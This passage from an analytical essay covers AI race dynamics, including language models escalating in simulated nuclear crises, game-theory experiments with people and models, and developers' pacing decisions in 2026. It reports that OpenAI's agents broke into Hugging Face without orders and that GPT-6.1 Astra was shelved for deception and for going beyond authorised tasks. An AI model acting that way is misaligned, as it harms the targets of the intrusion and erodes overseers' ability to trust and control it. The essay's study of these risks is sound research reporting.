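| 10,000 | 1,040 | 15% |

In the last row, a state would attack on evidence that is probably wrong. A state that fears catastrophe more is therefore more likely to attack by mistake, unless it fears war even more.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that such mistakes would be hard to avoid. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. They could also miss a real advance, because chips and data centres are fairly easy to watch but better algorithms are not. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing power.

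Mutual suspicion increases the risk of accidental escalation. If a state thinks its rival believes the state is close to superintelligence, it may expect an attack and strike first, even if it is not close. More spying could correct some errors, but a rival might not know whether the spies were checking on its progress or stealing its methods. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but consider this a problem with any race to superintelligence.

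A state could also mistake an accident for an attack. If an American laboratory's AI agents broke into a Chinese data centre without orders, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, officials in Beijing could take it for state sabotage. The planned US-Chinese channel for serious incidents could help prevent this if it covers such cases and each government believes the other's explanation.

### AI models in simulated crises

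Defence ministries are exploring the use of AI for analysis and advice, so researchers have tested how language models behave in crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight imaginary nations, all controlled by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a peaceful world, after an invasion and after a cyberattack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Most did so even from a peaceful start, and in rare cases models chose nuclear strikes.

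Payne tested newer models in 21 simulated crises between two nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident. The table shows how often each model went past certain levels of escalation.

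| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. As Schelling described, an accident is more likely to end in catastrophe if the two sides have already brought themselves close to it.

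No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent became less aggressive only 25 per cent of the time. In the brinkmanship model, war is unlikely because one side usually backs down. Leaders who followed advice from systems like these could therefore face a much higher risk of war.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. An AI race could create a similar deadline if a state believed that its rival would soon finish. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole increase. The setting also encouraged aggression, since one of the two imaginary leaders was inclined to take risks.

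*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of extended games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, and the combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

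The low rate of nuclear use is consistent with Payne's results, because a model in a long game has many chances to use nuclear weapons and a rival that keeps provoking it. The benchmark also found that advice was unstable. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in only some of its answers.

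The benchmark also offers some evidence about fear. In some versions, the researchers added that the crisis threatened the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. These additions raised the rate of nuclear threats and use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, and did not significantly lower it for any model. Because the researchers made both additions at once, the increase may come from the mention of a nuclear strike rather than the threat to survival.

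The researchers let models reject the listed options in a small sample of arms control questions, and 14 of the 24 answers rejected them and proposed cooperating on certain conditions instead. A plain choice between cooperation and refusal may therefore understate how open the models are to a bargain.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

An international rule requiring human control over weapons would address false alarms by giving people time to catch them. Governments discussing such rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on November 21, 2026, to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but did not commit to making it binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

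About 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. A treaty without the major military powers would not cover many of the weapons most likely to trigger one another. It could still slow the spread of such weapons to other countries, and activists say that armed drones able to choose their own targets have so far appeared only in isolated cases.

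### Which penalties reduce the risk of war

Many penalties that slow AI development would do little to prevent war. In the sabotage example with a catastrophe cost of 2,000, a state attacks if war would cost less than 1,100. Lowering this limit makes an attack less likely.

| Effect of a policy on the rival's project | Sabotage pays if war costs less than |
|---|---|
| No effect | 1,100 |
| It finishes later but is just as dangerous | 1,100 |
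| It shares enough of its gains to halve the state's loss of position | 1,000 |
| It is half as likely to cause a catastrophe | 600 |

A tax on computing power might only delay the project, giving governments more time to negotiate without making the finished AI any less threatening. Penalties for skipping safety work would do more to discourage an attack if they made the AI safer and the other state could confirm it. If a state feared its rival's dominance more than an accident, sharing the gains would matter more.

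Penalties for hiding projects or refusing inspections would reduce the risk of misreading a rival, even if development continued at the same speed. Penalties for fielding weapons that can attack without human approval would reduce the risk from false alarms, and could do so without affecting AI research. Sabotage slows development, but in this example, each government that carries it out runs a 20 per cent risk of starting a war.

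## How people, AI models and firms respond to these costs

Race models predict what players would do if they weighed every cost correctly. Researchers have only recently begun to check whether people weigh costs this way in an AI race, and AI companies also provided some evidence in 2026.

### An AI race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The company ahead at the end won 100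 units, worth £2.

The rules follow the race model of Han and colleagues, so the only danger was to the winner itself, which could lose everything it had earned. The probability of this loss was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. For a winner that had always chosen it, the probability was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting data, which guards against picking out patterns afterwards. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, people chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time at both risk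 levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

Game theory does not clearly predict a difference between the two groups, so this result may not mean that a larger cost would fail to slow a race. The table gives a player's expected earnings over a whole race if each player is either always careful or always careless.

| Maximum risk | Both careful | Careful against careless | Careless against careful | Both careless |
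|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 60 per cent, a player does better by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful (59 rather than 48.6) or careless (27.2 rather than 5.4). The same is true at 90 per cent, though the advantage of matching a careless rival is tiny. Both groups were therefore playing a stag hunt, in which mutual care and mutual carelessness are both stable. This holds for any maximum risk between about 52 and 92 per cent, so equal carelessness in the two groups does not refute the theory.

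The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a larger cost reduces the trust needed for restraint. Under these payoffs, a player at 60 per cent should be careful only if at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will be careful too, while a player at 90 per cent needs to be only 3 per cent sure. If people had responded to that difference, the 90 per cent group should have been far more careful.

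The predicted difference is even larger when players can copy their rival's last move. At 60 per cent, the only stable outcomes have players being careless almost all the time, whereas at 90 per cent the only stable strategy is to start carefully and then copy the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit their evolutionary model to the results only by assuming that people were barely more likely to copy a successful strategy than an unsuccessful one. The stakes may have been too small, or the races too short, for people to learn which strategy worked better.

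The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results. Its members chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time, and the difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in an analysis that allowed for other factors. The groups also differed in make-up, with South Africans accounting for 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. It is perhaps more surprising that 36 per cent of choices were safe, since in this group an always careless player would earn more than an always careful one against either kind of rival. Some people may have disliked choosing an option labelled "unsafe", which would be a small ethical cost, or they may have misjudged the odds.

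### Copying a rival's last move

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people tended to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. A player who would otherwise have rushed half the time did so about 70 per cent of the time after seeing the rival rush. Players in a stag hunt should behave this way if they treat the last move as a sign of the next one. The pattern is also consistent with the threat of retaliation that sustains restraint in repeated games.

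This finding was exploratory and needs a new experiment to confirm it. It was also weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). That analysis allows for some pairs being more careless than others throughout, and those differences may explain part of the apparent copying.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had been careful, those who were further ahead were less likely to rush, but the effect was only just significant and disappeared in one version of the analysis. Among players who had just rushed against a careful rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to rush. Only winners could suffer a setback, whereas a real laboratory in second place can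 still have a serious accident. A player who was sure to lose therefore risked nothing by rushing and gained 1.4 units a round.

The experiment suggests that people in a race focus more on their rival than on the exact size of a private risk. The game did not include a shared catastrophe, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to one.

### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. Claude Sonnet 5 chose unsafe development 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent.

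The next table shows how five of the AI models responded to the size of the risk. The theory row gives the evolutionary model's prediction when players reliably copy success. The human figures exclude the first round.

| Share of unsafe choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
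| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The three Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but far less so than the theory predicts, and the two GPT models hardly responded. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, rushing almost every time at 10 per cent risk and almost never at 90 per cent. It rushed about a third of the time overall, which suggests that it was also careful at 60 per cent, where the simple version of the game allows either outcome. A player facing a copy of itself has unusually good reason to expect the copy to make the same choice, so this result is only weak evidence of whether Claude would trust a different rival.

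GPT-5.4-nano rushed about as often as people did, but the data suggest it did so for different reasons. The rival's last move was the best predictor of people's next move but one of the worst predictors of GPT-5.4-nano's. People also varied much more. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and human players showed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fit one of just two.

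The models' choices depended heavily on their instructions. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues told the models how much risk the company's executive liked to take, on a six-step scale. Moving from the lowest step to the highest increased the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A government or company that consulted such a model could therefore get cautious or reckless advice by changing one sentence in the instructions.

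It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked this thoroughly for only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It was right 97 per cent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 per cent when updating the state of the race and 17 per cent when calculating expected payoffs. Larger models may do much better. But a low rate of unsafe choices could reflect a general preference for the word "safe" as easily as a judgement about costs.

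### Dilemmas described in words

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on a much wider range of situations. They used GPT-5.1 to turn suitable entries from a catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each structured as a simple game. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

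Each model again faced a copy of itself. Overall, the pairs reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61 per cent of the time. The table shows how often they did so in the three games most relevant to a race. In chicken, the worst outcome for each side occurs when both rush.

| Best joint outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |
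| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |

In the RAND model, a growing danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, which makes restraint rational. Gemini 3 Flash behaved much as the RAND model would predict, cooperating rarely in the prisoner's dilemma and usually in the stag hunt. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated less in the stag hunt, even though they had more reason to cooperate there. The comparison is rough because the two games used different stories, but it suggests that some models were responding to something other than the payoffs.

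The stories seem to have strongly affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit numbers to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken scenarios, the share of best joint outcomes fell by about 11 percentage points. When they removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the numbers, the models made the selfish choice about 91 per cent of the time. Describing the people who might be harmed may work somewhat like an ethical cost that disappears when the same decision is presented as a table of payoffs.

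The researchers also told six of the models that an institution was in place to help the two sides cooperate. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, more than penalties, side payments, binding contracts or an exchange of messages did. In games of chicken, a model often pressed ahead once it heard that the other side would give way, and the share of mutual crashes rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts. If a race were a game of chicken, a public promise of restraint could therefore encourage a rival to rush.

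Pairing different models lowered the scores by 6 points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. Scrupulous developers face the same one-sided problem.

Neither study can show how a ministry or a company would behave. An institution has staff who disagree, lawyers, shareholders and months to reconsider, whereas these models responded to a short description and faced no consequences. The results are more useful as evidence about the advice AI might give leaders, and about how AI agents might act if they one day make such decisions themselves.

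### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training its models, and he later suggested that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. The training pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI added security controls, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

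Anthropic also changed its pace temporarily. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions, and thought companies still lacked serious preventive controls. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to back international work on the tools that pacing would require.

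In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems included deception and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

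Anthropic's largest step, announced at the end of November, was to delay pretraining by at least six weeks. It had decided to require better security and alignment before training its next generation of models, so it moved the start from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on the post added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

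Alongside the announcement, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside each company. It would also limit how far AI could improve itself without people, and set a pace for the most advanced systems. He rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says careful developers can make the risk very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

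On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If firms could appear to stay within the limits while secretly rushing, the agreement would not give them reason to trust each other.

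These steps differ in how much a company gives up by taking them. A company that proposes a rule binding everyone gives up nothing if rivals refuse, so one that intends to rush could make the proposal as easily as one that wants to slow down. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint because it applies whatever rivals do. But Lifland's group estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

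### Whether warnings slow the race

In a draft from May 2026, two months before the OpenAI incident, Tan predicted that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race because the winner would still take everything. Many people instead expect such a "Chernobyl moment" to frighten developers into cooperating. Tan also considered voluntary pauses unlikely to work.

The events of 2026 are a weak test of Tan's prediction in either direction. If the prediction means that warnings have no effect at all, OpenAI's two-week pause contradicts it. But OpenAI stopped only briefly to repair its security and then carried on, so it hardly left the race. The incident was also much smaller than the Chernobyl disaster, and Tan's players are states deciding whether to deploy artificial general intelligence, not firms deciding when to train their next model.

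By his own formula, a state would wait longer before deploying if an incident showed that its AI was less likely to be safe. An incident that showed only that a catastrophe would be worse than expected would change nothing. OpenAI's agents gave their developers the first kind of warning.

The formula also implies that an accident at one developer could make a rival hurry, if the rival concluded that it was the safer of the two. Anthropic instead delayed its training, which is slight evidence against this prediction. However, Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, and may have become less sure of its own safety too.

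OpenAI's pause is what the models with a private setback predict. The break-in exposed the company to embarrassment, repair costs and eventually California's lawsuit, all of which fell mainly on OpenAI. The pause therefore does not show that a shared danger restrains anyone.

### Other reasons to slow down

A company may have commercial reasons to appear careful. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's initiative as part of a long effort to build a story about safety that strengthens its market position. Anthropic raised the idea of a global slowdown in June. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that government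 intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The training delay supports him to some extent, since it came after Giansiracusa's remark and presumably involves some sacrifice. But the delay was partly meant to keep thieves from taking the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company concerned only with profit would also want to prevent that. Similarly, a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even if it did not fear a catastrophe.

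Regulation could also matter, because a firm that expects new rules has an interest in shaping them. California sued OpenAI two weeks before both companies published their proposals. The suit cannot explain OpenAI's pause in the summer, which came months earlier, though the company may already have expected legal trouble. Finally, a company short of money or computing power may lose little by postponing a training run, and can present the delay as caution.

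These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different patterns.

| Main reason for a delay | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Fear of catastrophe | Delays lengthen when tests reveal more danger, and cover internal use as well as release |
| Commercial position | Delays are longest when the firm is ahead, and end when a rival catches up |
| Regulation | Delays cluster around lawsuits, votes and inspections |
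| Cost | Delays follow shortages of money or computing power, and the firm uses what it saves to serve customers |

To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know when each company planned, started and stopped its training runs, what the safety tests had found by then, and how it used its computing power in the meantime. They would need this information for several companies and many decisions, because a single delay usually fits more than one pattern. Evaluators who work inside the companies could collect it. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, but a comparison would require its rivals to do the same.

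It would help if companies announced in advance what would end a delay. Anthropic has given a date, January, and a goal of reaching a higher standard of security and alignment. If it has not met that standard by January and trains the model anyway, competition will be the more likely explanation for its choices. Waiting longer while a rival moves ahead would be much stronger evidence that a developer can accept a real loss for the sake of safety.
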